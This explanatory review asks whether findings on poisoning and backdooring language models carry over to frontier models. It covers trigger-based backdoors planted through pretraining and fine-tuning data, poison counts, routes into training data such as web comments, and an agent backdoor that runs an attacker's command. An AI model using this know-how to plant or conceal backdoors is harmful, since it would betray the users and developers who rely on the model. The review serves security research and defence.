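# Gaps in the evidence on whether language model poisoning findings carry over to frontier models

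## How poisoning experiments on language models work

A large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training runs through billions or trillions of tokens and adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to improve its predictions. Much of the text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. In data poisoning, an attacker takes advantage of this by adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The aim may be a general bias, such as a preference for one car maker over another, or a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger (a word, a phrase or some other feature). A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because testers who do not know the trigger have no reason to type it.

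A harmless example of poisoning is a model trained to switch from English to German when it meets a certain nonsense phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. In the paper's better-known experiment, 250 poisoned documents made models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger. It is not yet known whether such results carry over to frontier models, the most capable models at a given date, which are trained with close to the largest amount of computation then in use.

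*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers and finds that researchers define "poisoning" differently. Some use the word only for tampering with data, while others include attackers who control the training procedure and hand over a finished model. Tampering with data gives an attacker very different powers from controlling training, and it is the relevant threat for a company that trains its own models on outside text.

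### One experiment from start to finish

Souly and colleagues ran the German experiment on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Its developers published checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so the researchers could resume from the halfway point instead of training from scratch.

The researchers deliberately chose German because an unprompted switch of language is abnormal at every stage of training and easy to score, and the score hardly depends on how capable the model is. A real attacker might prefer a trigger that makes the model answer dangerous requests, but a model fresh from its first training stage has not yet learned to refuse them, so the backdoor would not show until after safety training. The drawback of using German is that it makes the test less realistic. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the study, notes in its own account that earlier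 work had found code backdoors and safety bypasses harder to achieve than gibberish.

The poisoned examples were ordinary documents that switch to German after the trigger. They made up 10, 25 or 50% of each poisoned batch, and a poisoned batch came at every training step, every second step or every fifth. The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is their share of the training data. With a fixed poison count, the poisoning rate falls as the dataset grows. In the gibberish experiment, 250 documents were 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

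Document counts also need care, because documents vary in length. Those 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used as few as 2,500 documents, ten times as many, but these made up 0.0005% of a 100-billion-token dataset, or about 500,000 tokens, which is nearly the same amount of text.

After training, the researchers sample the model's output under different conditions and compute three scores:

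- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour, here the switch to German.
- Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model stays in its original language.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts containing a similar but wrong phrase on which the model also stays in its original language.

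A high attack success rate (ASR) with low near-trigger accuracy would mean that the model had learned a broader rule, such as switching to German after any odd phrase. In the Pythia runs that started from late checkpoints, poisoning did not change clean accuracy but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat. Further training on clean data soon restored near-trigger accuracy.

Then comes a comparison with a model trained on clean data only, which matters more than it may seem. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned (trained further, on a small dataset) Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, on 1,000 examples of which 100 carried poison. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the original model scored 95% and the poisoned one 75%. Taken alone, that looks like damage from the poison. But a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without any poison scored only 50%, so the fine-tuning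 itself was enough to explain the loss. (Each figure comes from one model and 100 questions.)

Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into agents that type commands into a terminal. They poisoned some of the models to plant a backdoor that makes the agent issue the attacker's command when a trigger is present. In the controls, models trained without poison never issued the command, with or without the trigger, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. The attack therefore needs both the poison and the trigger to succeed at an appreciable rate.

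A single run can still give a misleading result, so both teams repeated their main pretraining runs with three seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and changing it gives an independent repeat. Testing another model family is a different check, because it can change the data, tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), architecture and training recipe all at once. A family is a set of models that one developer releases together, and its models usually share these features.

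### Attack success rate and Pass@k

Attack success rate (ASR) is the average of s(x) over the triggered test prompts x, where s(x) is 1 if the answer shows the attacker's behaviour and 0 otherwise. Fendley and colleagues define persistence as the same average after some change to the model, such as further training on clean data.

Experiments measure different things. For attacks meant to produce gibberish, Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 over output without the trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that a model assigns to two sentences with the company names swapped. Those probabilities can shift without changing what the model writes.

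The most treacherous difference is in how many answers the researchers draw. Language models pick tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can give a harmless answer once and the attacker's behaviour the next time. Pass@k is the share of prompts on which at least one of k sampled answers shows the behaviour. If each answer succeeds independently with probability p, then

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

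If an attack succeeds on 8% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 32 independent attempts is 1 − 0.92^32, or about 93%. Counting any success among the 32 therefore makes an attack that usually fails look nearly certain to work.

Hu and colleagues use Pass@32 as their main measure. They argue, fairly as a point about risk, that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. They also report Pass@1, the average success rate of single answers, for the same models. The table gives both measures for their strongest attack after all training stages. The last column shows the Pass@32 that the formula predicts from Pass@1.

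| Model size | Pass@1 | Pass@32, measured | Pass@32, if every answer had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | about 20% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | about 97% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | nearly 100% |

The formula overshoots because the chance of success varies between prompts and between training seeds, and extra samples help little where that chance is close to zero. For example, if half the prompts never work and the other half work 22% of the time, Pass@1 is 11% and Pass@32 is about 50%, close to the middle row. So nobody can convert a published Pass@32 into a single-answer rate without the underlying data. Applying the formula to the 92.7% would give a single-answer rate of about 8%, when the true figure is 51%.

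The choice of measure also changes how steep a trend looks. Between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Pass@32 less than doubles while Pass@1 grows almost fivefold. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that in tests of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), repeated sampling changes what is being measured, and that comparing the result with a one-shot ASR is "apples-to-oranges".

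### The stages of training and who can reach them

Companies build a production model in several stages, and an attacker with access to one stage may not have access to the next. The stages typically run in this order:

1. Data collection and filtering. Developers crawl the web, extract the text and throw most of it away. Anyone who can publish a page or post a comment can try to get in. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments by simulation: 3.4% of crawled pages had a comment section, text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters, which multiplies out to about 0.13%. Advertisements failed altogether, because their content does not appear in the extracted text.

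2. Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Whatever survived the filters goes in. Some of the corpus now comes from other models: *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly documented models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a 22-trillion-token corpus and about 10 trillion synthetic pretraining tokens. When Graf and colleagues passed poison through a model that rewrites web text, the rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

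3. Midtraining, which continues the same prediction task on more carefully selected data. For the largest K2-Horizon model this meant about 1.9 trillion tokens of long documents, code, reasoning and records of agents at work. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that frontier models now include such a stage and that developers have published little about how they build it. An outsider's text presumably gets in only if the selection favours it. Dataset suppliers and staff have a more direct route.

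4. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example prompts and answers. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply this data and that an attacker could infiltrate them, though they add that the practical feasibility has had less study than web poisoning. Publishers of open SFT datasets could reach it as well.

5. Preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The people who could poison it are the raters, their employers and the publishers of preference datasets.

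6. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a checking program or another model scores the result. An attacker would normally need to tamper with the tasks, the environment or the scoring. There may be one opening for outsiders: K2-Horizon's training includes practice with a search engine, and if a system of this kind returns live web pages, strangers' text enters the training run as material that the model reads.

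Stages 4 to 6 make up post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Hu and colleagues note that attacks on the stages after pretraining assume access that ordinary web users do not have. This is why poison planted in pretraining gets so much attention, and why it matters whether that poison survives the later stages.

Developers don't always follow this order. For K2-Horizon's largest model, they first trained five separate specialists with reinforcement learning, then merged them and finished with SFT. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, starts with SFT, runs six stages of reinforcement learning and tool training, and ends with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Experiments usually simplify the sequence. Hu and colleagues included SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning but no midtraining, and they say that midtraining's effect on poison is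 unknown. Many researchers skip pretraining and poison a fine-tuning run instead. That run may be full fine-tuning, which updates all the model's weights, or LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed (QLoRA also stores the fixed weights at low precision).

### What a claim about frontier models adds

Each experiment samples a few points of one relation:

ASR = f(N, D, n, R, B, F)

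Here N is the number of parameters, D the amount of clean data, n the poison count, R the training recipe, B the target behaviour and F the model family. A claim about frontier models extrapolates f beyond the tested values of several variables at once. Souly and colleagues trained their main models on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, which a 2022 study found most efficient for a fixed compute budget. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 22 trillion tokens, roughly 3,000 per parameter. So even at a size the experiments cover, a current model can have trained on far more clean text than the poisoned models did.

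"Scale" also means different things in different papers. Souly and colleagues held n fixed and increased N and D together. In their main comparison, Hu and colleagues held n and D fixed and increased N. The two designs therefore test f at different combinations of n, N and D, none of which matches a frontier training run.

Discussions of these results often run together three claims that need different evidence.

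One claim is that a real attacker could plant enough poisoned examples to leave a working backdoor in a finished frontier model. A single demonstration would establish this. The claim doesn't require the number of poisoned examples to stay constant as training data grows. If the number grew in direct proportion to the data, the 250 documents for a 13-billion-parameter model would become about 14,500 for K2-Horizon's largest model, which was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Planting that many would be much more work, but it doesn't sound impossible.

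Another claim is that the attack needs the same number of poisoned samples at any scale to reach a given success rate. Testing this takes measurements at several sizes, with the behaviour and the recipe held fixed. The claim could hold at the end of pretraining but fail after post-training. According to Anthropic's account, it is unclear how far the pattern will hold for larger models or more complex behaviours.

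The boldest claim is that attacks get easier with scale, which can mean two things. Souly and colleagues write that attacks "become easier" because a larger corpus offers more places to plant text while the number of poisoned documents needed stays nearly constant. This concerns the attacker's opportunities, and it would follow from a constant count even if larger models were no more susceptible. Hu and colleagues make a claim about susceptibility itself, based on attack success rates that rose with model size in their main experiments. Graf and colleagues found something closer to the opposite after supervised fine-tuning. Their 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while their 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Their poison was a brand preference with no trigger, so this result does not strictly contradict Hu and colleagues' finding. It is quite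 possible that poison becomes easier to plant as models grow but harder to preserve through post-training.

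## Three readings of the existing results

Researchers draw three conclusions from experiments like these. Some expect the findings to carry over to frontier models and the problem to get worse with scale. Others doubt this, because developers filter their data and train heavily after pretraining, and because the behaviours that need little poison are the simplest ones. A third view is that the experiments were not designed to show which of these views is right. Researchers do not divide into separate groups by view, and Souly and colleagues give arguments for all three.

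### The findings carry over and scale makes matters worse

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0.5 to 2% were poisoned. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, and the researchers conclude that the vulnerability "will likely increase with scale".

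Bowen and colleagues offer two explanations for the trend towards greater vulnerability in larger models. Larger models may learn more from each example, which should help an attacker plant almost any behaviour. Or safety training may be easier to undo in larger models, in which case the trend is weak evidence about poison that works in other ways. They suggest checking whether the trend is steeper for harmful behaviours than for benign ones. Only one of their three datasets plants a backdoor (insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year), and for that dataset the trend was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

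Souly and colleagues attribute the near-constant poison count to two effects that roughly cancel: extra clean data dilutes the poison, and larger models need fewer examples to learn something. Combining this with the results of Bowen and colleagues, they go beyond their point about the attacker's growing opportunities and infer that "larger models trained on more data will be increasingly susceptible".

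That last step doesn't follow from a constant count. Suppose the number of poisoned documents needed for a working backdoor, n\*, depends on the amount of clean data D and the number of parameters N like this:

n\* ∝ D^b / N^a

In the main pretraining runs D grew in proportion to N, so a constant n\* means that a and b are about equal. Models that grow this way become neither easier nor harder to poison, and they become easier only if data grows more slowly than parameters. Some developers have instead increased data faster than parameters. K2-Horizon's 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 150 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data. Taking b = 0.1 and b = 0.5 as illustrations, that would raise the required count from 250 documents to about 400 and about 3,000 respectively, though even 3,000 is not many. If b is zero, 250 documents remain enough, but then a is zero too and larger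 models are no easier to poison. The argument that susceptibility rises with model size therefore requires some dilution, which also makes poisoning harder when a model trains far past the Chinchilla-optimal point.

Hu and colleagues expect the vulnerability "to be at least as severe at production scale" because attack success in their agent experiment rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off at 4 billion parameters. They hypothesize that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Bowen and colleagues cite a consistent finding from a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which safety training removed backdoors less effectively from larger models.

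However, Hu and colleagues measured the size trend with poison at 0.1% of the pretraining data, which would be about 15 billion tokens of K2-Horizon's 15.1-trillion-token corpus. They tested much lower rates only on the largest model, with one seed. Extending the results to a frontier model poisoned by a few hundred documents means assuming that the size trend holds at tiny doses. It also means assuming that the number of poisoned documents needed, which was nearly constant across model sizes for simple behaviours, stays nearly constant for behaviours worth an attacker's effort. Neither assumption is absurd, but no experiment has tested them together.

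### The findings may not carry over

Much of the caution comes from the people who ran the experiments. Anthropic has doubts about extrapolating the pattern, and it also calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main obstacle is getting text into the training set at all, rather than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make the page longer. The attack then has to withstand post-training and any targeted defences.

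Anthropic offers this partly as a reason why publishing the results does more good than harm, but moving last helps defenders only if they can find the poison. Hu and colleagues argue that filters would need near-perfect recall because so little of the corpus is poisoned. Their most effective documents were ordinary prose, with little for a filter to catch. The point about longer pages may also be weaker than it looks. Souly and colleagues found that putting more poison in each training batch raised the number of poisoned examples needed. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so one very long page might have less effect than the same text spread across the web.

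Filtering increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. Given the odds that Graf and colleagues simulated, an attacker who posted comments on random pages would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 into the corpus. An attacker who picked only pages that accept comments would need about 6,300. Comments are also usually much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, so the real numbers would probably be higher.

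The argument that later training removes backdoors was stronger in 2025 than it is now. Souly and colleagues wrote that year that "we do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks", since they had not put their models through realistic post-training. They called the earlier evidence inconclusive. One study had found that gibberish backdoors survived SFT and DPO, but its models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the large ones had not trained on Chinchilla-optimal amounts of data. Hubinger and colleagues did not plant their backdoors during pretraining. Since then, an agent backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues has survived post-training, so a sceptic can no longer claim that post-training generally removes backdoors. The sceptic can still point to midtraining, to the much longer post-training of commercial models and to the opposite size trend that Graf and colleagues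 found after SFT.

The behaviours tested were also simple. Producing gibberish takes no skill, unlike slipping a subtle flaw into working code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible, but says it "does not by itself prove" that so few documents could teach a frontier model a complex policy for stealing data. The paper also notes that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Souly and colleagues trained dense models, which use all of them.

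This argument assumes that more complex behaviours require more poison, which Souly and colleagues list as an open question. An attacker can also cause complex harm by teaching the model a simple behaviour. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the model only has to reproduce one memorised command, which fetches a script that the attacker can rewrite at any time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the same durability for actions that the model must adapt to its surroundings.

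### The experiments cannot decide between the two

In 2023 there was little evidence for a size trend. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) concluded that larger models are easier to poison, because in one experiment a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified texts more than twice as often as a 770-million-parameter model. Bowen and colleagues object that the study had two experiments, only three model sizes from a single family, and no error bars or statistical analysis. The results also conflicted, since the 11-billion-parameter model was the least susceptible in the other experiment, which aimed to degrade the model's answers.

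Part of this criticism applies to newer work by Hu and colleagues, who repeated their main runs but also tested only three sizes from one family. Bowen and colleagues covered eight families and found that the trend probably reverses in one of them, Google's Gemma-2, with larger versions less susceptible. They suggest that distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) may be the cause, or that the smallest Gemma-2 is unusually weak. If a training detail can reverse the trend, a trend from one family is a poor guide to a frontier model whose training details are secret.

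Model size and data per parameter also vary together. Hu and colleagues used a fixed dataset, which comes to about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. The largest model may have been more vulnerable because of its size or because it had less data per parameter.

Such overlaps would be easier to live with if each variable had its own separate effect, because one could then add up results from different papers. Two recent studies suggest otherwise. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison worsens a model's predictions on clean text. If ε is the poisoning rate, the relative rise in perplexity was roughly

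Δ ≈ C · ε^a

The exponent a here is unrelated to the a above. Both C and a changed with model size and during training, so comparing models at different points in training mixes the effects of size and training. In a simplified mathematical model, the exponent also depends on the amount of data per parameter. It is q/(q + 2) when data and parameters grow in proportion, and 2 − 2/q when data is abundant, where q describes how common extreme values are in the data. For q = 3, cutting the poisoning rate tenfold reduces the damage about 4-fold in the first case and 21-fold in the second. The study concerns general damage at fairly high poisoning rates and includes no backdoors, so it is more useful as a reason for caution about extrapolation than as evidence about attacks.

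The effect of adding clean data also varies, and in one experiment it strengthened the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers in response to prompts containing a certain user name. They then trained a copy of the original model on 5,000 of these poisoned lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number lists to the training data, the model answered in German for 72% of prompts with that name and for none of the prompts without it. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no ordinary ones, the rate was at most 4%.

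The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples alone leave the cause of the behaviour ambiguous. In a simple model, the number task contributes w₁ to the behaviour and the trigger contributes w₂. The task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned examples, so the data determines only the sum w₁ + w₂, and the model tends to associate the behaviour with the task. Clean examples of the same task show that w₁ is close to zero, so the trigger must account for the whole effect. Unrelated clean data weakened the backdoor instead.

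Including examples without the trigger probably matters more in fine-tuning, since a pretraining corpus is already full of text without it. In their fine-tuning runs, Souly and colleagues paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and got a refusal. Clarke and colleagues found that this kind of contrast strengthened the backdoor, so the near-constant count of poisoned examples might be different for a dataset without such pairs.

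The agnostic view is weak because every study has confounds, so one could hold it about any set of results. Bowen and colleagues found an effect in the same direction as Hu and colleagues using very different methods, which is some evidence that confounds don't explain the result.

### Where the readings part

The readings lead to different predictions on five points:

| Point | Carries over and gets worse | May not carry over | Current designs cannot decide |
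|---|---|---|---|
| Size and data | The required poison count stays flat or falls as models and datasets grow | The count rises with data per parameter and with the complexity of the behaviour | The trend changes when size and data vary separately, and with the kind of clean data |
| Later training | Backdoors survive it, and survive better in larger models | Full commercial post-training removes most of them | Survival depends on the recipe and the behaviour, with no single trend by size |
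| LoRA | Full fine-tuning shows the same size trend | LoRA results overstate the risk from poison planted in pretraining | Switching to full fine-tuning changes the size of the trend, perhaps its direction |
| Closed models | A small dose in pretraining leaves a working backdoor in the finished model | The same dose leaves little or nothing | Results differ between developers in ways that published model sizes don't explain |
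| Reliability of comparisons | The trend holds up with more seeds and families, and exceptions stay rare | It flattens or reverses under realistic doses and full pipelines | Differences between families are as large as the effect of size |

LoRA is on the list because Bowen and colleagues used QLoRA for all their open models. They argue that such methods are common in practice and that none of their attack scenarios requires full fine-tuning. That argument is reasonable for a company that fine-tunes with LoRA, but the results don't show whether model size has the same effect when training updates every weight. They ask others to check this.

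For closed models, the dispute is about poison that enters during pretraining. Bowen and colleagues have already planted harmful behaviour in some of OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service, which is consistent with all three readings. A long period without a reported case would not settle much either, because sceptics would expect it and so would anyone who thinks that backdoors stay hidden from people who don't know the trigger.

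## Model size and the amount of training data

The claim that an attacker needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents rests mainly on one set of training runs. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each had a Chinchilla-optimal dataset, ranging from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. The researchers poisoned each size with 100, 250 or 500 documents scattered at random through the corpus, and repeated these runs for the two smaller sizes with half and with double the data. They trained each of the 24 combinations with three seeds, producing 72 models.

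Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it the openings of 300 unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, which made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. According to Anthropic's charts, by the end of training 250 documents had raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the other three. With 500 documents, the increase was between about 355 and 460 in all four models.

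These final results fix the required count only loosely, somewhere between 100 and 250 at each size. Suppose it grows as a power of the dataset size, D^k. The steepest growth that fits would run from just over 100 documents at 12 billion tokens to 250 at 260 billion:

k = ln(250/100) / ln(260/12) ≈ 0.30

If that growth continued, poisoning a Chinchilla-optimal run on 15 trillion tokens would take about 840 documents. The difference between 250 and 840 documents would hardly matter to an attacker, but the estimate assumes that the same power law holds over almost 60 times more data.

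Measurements during training narrow the range for how many poisoned documents are needed. In the runs with 250 poisoned documents, the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish about 45% of the way through training, after about 110 of them. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began after about 140 to 150, and the smallest model after about 190. The order doesn't follow model size, so the differences look more like noise than a trend.

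### Do larger models offset the dilution?

Souly and colleagues propose that larger models make up for the extra clean data by learning more from each example. Their main comparison can't test this, because model size and the amount of data increase together. Their runs with half and double the data can test part of it, since they vary the data fourfold at a fixed model size. With all three amounts of data, the 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, and the 2-billion-parameter model after roughly 100 to 200.

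In the formula n\* ∝ D^b / N^a from the previous section, b measures how strongly clean data dilutes the poison. If b were 0.5, the required count would double over a fourfold range of data, and the charts would probably show it. If b were 0.1, the count would rise by only 15%, which is too small to detect in three noisy runs. Strong dilution therefore looks unlikely for this attack, but these runs are not enough to tell weak dilution from none.

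*Hubble*, a study of memorization by Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), separated the effects of size and data more cleanly. The researchers trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, in every combination, with and without a set of inserted texts. The texts included book passages, artificial biographies and test questions, and the researchers randomly chose how many copies of each to insert, from none to 256. With the same number of copies, models memorized the texts less strongly when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. The 8-billion-parameter models memorized texts from fewer copies than the smaller ones.

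If the effects of model size and the amount of training data roughly cancel, a fixed number of copies of a text should affect Chinchilla-optimal models of any size about equally. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports a similar result for benchmark questions planted in the training data. The accuracy gained from seeing the questions showed no clear trend with model size, although the models were small. The 774-million-parameter model gained 15 percentage points from four repeats.

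The proposed mechanism therefore does operate on memorized text. A fivefold increase in data weakened memories in *Hubble*, yet varying the amount of data fourfold had no visible effect on the gibberish backdoor. One possible reason is that clean text contains plenty of material that resembles a biography or a test question, and this material competes with what the model memorized. A nonsense trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so nothing in the clean data teaches the model a different response to it.

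Results from Graf and colleagues point the same way. They kept the poisoning rate fixed while their models grew from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and the data grew in proportion, so the largest model saw about 20 times as much poison as the smallest. If the amount of poison alone decided the outcome, the bias should have grown. Before fine-tuning it stayed roughly stable, particularly at the higher rates. Their poison favoured one well-known company over a rival, and the web is full of other text about both. (The measure also has a ceiling of 100%, which may have hidden some growth.)

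If competition is the explanation, the number of poisoned examples needed could stay nearly constant when clean text never contains the trigger, but grow with the data when clean text contradicts the behaviour being taught. Some of the more worrying triggers are ordinary strings. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a company's name, which can appear in a victim's own request. But they trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their results do not show whether more clean data would weaken that backdoor.

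Theory gives partial support for a low count. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance α (the strength of the trigger) and gives them the wrong label. If the neuron can only draw a straight boundary, the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate (ASR) follows

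α ∝ π^(−1/2)

If the neuron also has a curved feature that lines up with the trigger, the requirement becomes

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

The second law is much more favorable to the attacker. With 250 documents, the poisoning rate fell about 22-fold between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models. To compensate, an attacker would have to make the trigger about 4.7 times stronger under the first law and about 2.2 times stronger under the second. In experiments with small image classifiers, attackers had the same advantage against networks that learn features.

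This explains why dilution might hurt an attack less than expected, but it doesn't imply that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant. The trigger was the same string at every model size, so the theory predicts a weaker attack on the larger models unless they respond more strongly to that string. The derivation also assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't include the number of documents.

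Poisoning seems to require a minimum number of poisoned examples in some settings. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on outdated bird names, which can make the model write as if it lived in the 19th century, and used a user name as the trigger. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, the model did so on 77.3% of triggered prompts. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total number of examples, it did so on 7.7%. The lower proportion of poisoned examples is a poor explanation for the drop, because adding clean examples to the original 600 also lowered that proportion but made the effect stronger.

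### Whether the resumed Pythia runs can replace training from scratch

For the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia-6.9B from saved checkpoints. They restored both the weights and the optimizer's internal state (the running averages that set the size of each update), and kept the original batch size of 1,024 sequences. The resumed training therefore closely matched how the original run would have continued.

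In one test, the researchers resumed training from three checkpoints of a 143,000-step run, at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000, and used ten batches made up entirely of poisoned data. By the last checkpoint, the model had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, roughly four times as many as at the first. It still learned the backdoor after about four poisoned batches from every checkpoint, across three seeds. The researchers used the same low learning rate (the setting that scales each weight update) for all three checkpoints so that differences in the training schedule wouldn't affect the comparison. With the original learning rates, the number of batches was similar, but the earliest checkpoint gave noisier results.

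The checkpoint test is good evidence that a model doesn't become harder to poison just because it has already been trained on a lot of clean text. But when a model is trained from scratch, most of the clean text comes between the poisoned documents, where it can make the model forget them. The test cannot show the effect of that dilution because all of its clean text comes before the poison.

The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't transfer between the two experiments either. Four batches hold about 4,100 poisoned sequences, roughly 16 times the 250 documents that were enough in training from scratch. The experiments differ in target behaviour, model family, learning rate and poison density, and dense batches make each poisoned example less effective. In the resumed runs with mixed batches, the lowest poisoning rate that Souly and colleagues give is 0.1%, about 14 times the highest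 rate in the 250-document runs.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs can depend heavily on the learning rate. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch to German, they needed 20 poisoned examples to exceed an 80% attack success rate with a learning-rate multiplier of 16, and 90 with a multiplier of 1. Increasing the clean data a hundredfold left the required number between 50 and 90. A frontier developer's choice of learning rate could therefore matter more than the size of its dataset, at least in fine-tuning.

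Resumed runs also provide little evidence about how long a backdoor lasts. After poisoning Pythia at the halfway point, Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps and saw the attack success rate decline slowly. The rate fell at different speeds for different mixtures of poison, and one mixture's rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. They declined to generalize from three such cases. The original schedule had about 72,000 steps left, so 1,700 steps cover only about 2% of the clean training that would have followed.

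The amount of training that follows the inserted texts can make a large difference to whether a model retains them. Wei and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models with the texts in only one quarter of pretraining. The finished model no longer retained the texts when they appeared in the first quarter, but when they appeared in the last, it retained them better than a model trained on them throughout. Testing a resumed run soon after the poison is added is therefore likely to overstate how much of its effect would survive if the poison came early.

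Resumed training works well for comparing mixtures of poison on the same model with little compute. It is a poor substitute for training from scratch when measuring how many documents an attacker needs or whether the backdoor remains at the end of training. Before using it for those measurements, someone would need to plant the same poison in the same model with both methods and compare the results. Souly and colleagues did not make that comparison, since they tested a gibberish backdoor in their own models and a German-language backdoor in Pythia.

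### The curve fitted to the fine-tuning runs

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that describe their results. They used symbolic regression, a computer search through expressions built from simple operations such as multiplication, powers and logarithms, and kept the simplest formula with an average error below 0.01 on held-out data. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger, they obtained

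ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones.

With no poisoned examples, the exponent 0.86^β is 1 and the formula gives an ASR of 0.86/n, which is practically zero. Each poisoned example shrinks the exponent by 14%, so at β = 20 it is about 0.049. With n = 100,000, the ASR is then 0.86 × 100,000^(−0.049), or about 0.49. With a billion examples, it is about 0.31.

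| Poisoned examples (β) | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Each row of the table shows how dilution affects the ASR. The effect is large when there are barely enough poisoned examples for the attack to work, and very small when there are more than enough. Solving the formula for β suggests that clean data matters even less, since using about 24 poisoned examples instead of 20 would restore the ASR to 0.49 at a billion examples. The required number of poisoned examples grows roughly as log(log n), so it barely changes over any realistic range of n.

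The last column is extrapolated, because the experiments stopped at 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues warn that many functions look alike within the range they studied, and that small changes to the data or to the operations allowed in the search can produce a different equation. For example, a straight line on a logarithmic scale through the first two values in the β = 20 row would give 0.24 at a billion examples instead of 0.31. Another function could fit just as well up to 100,000 examples and then fall much faster.

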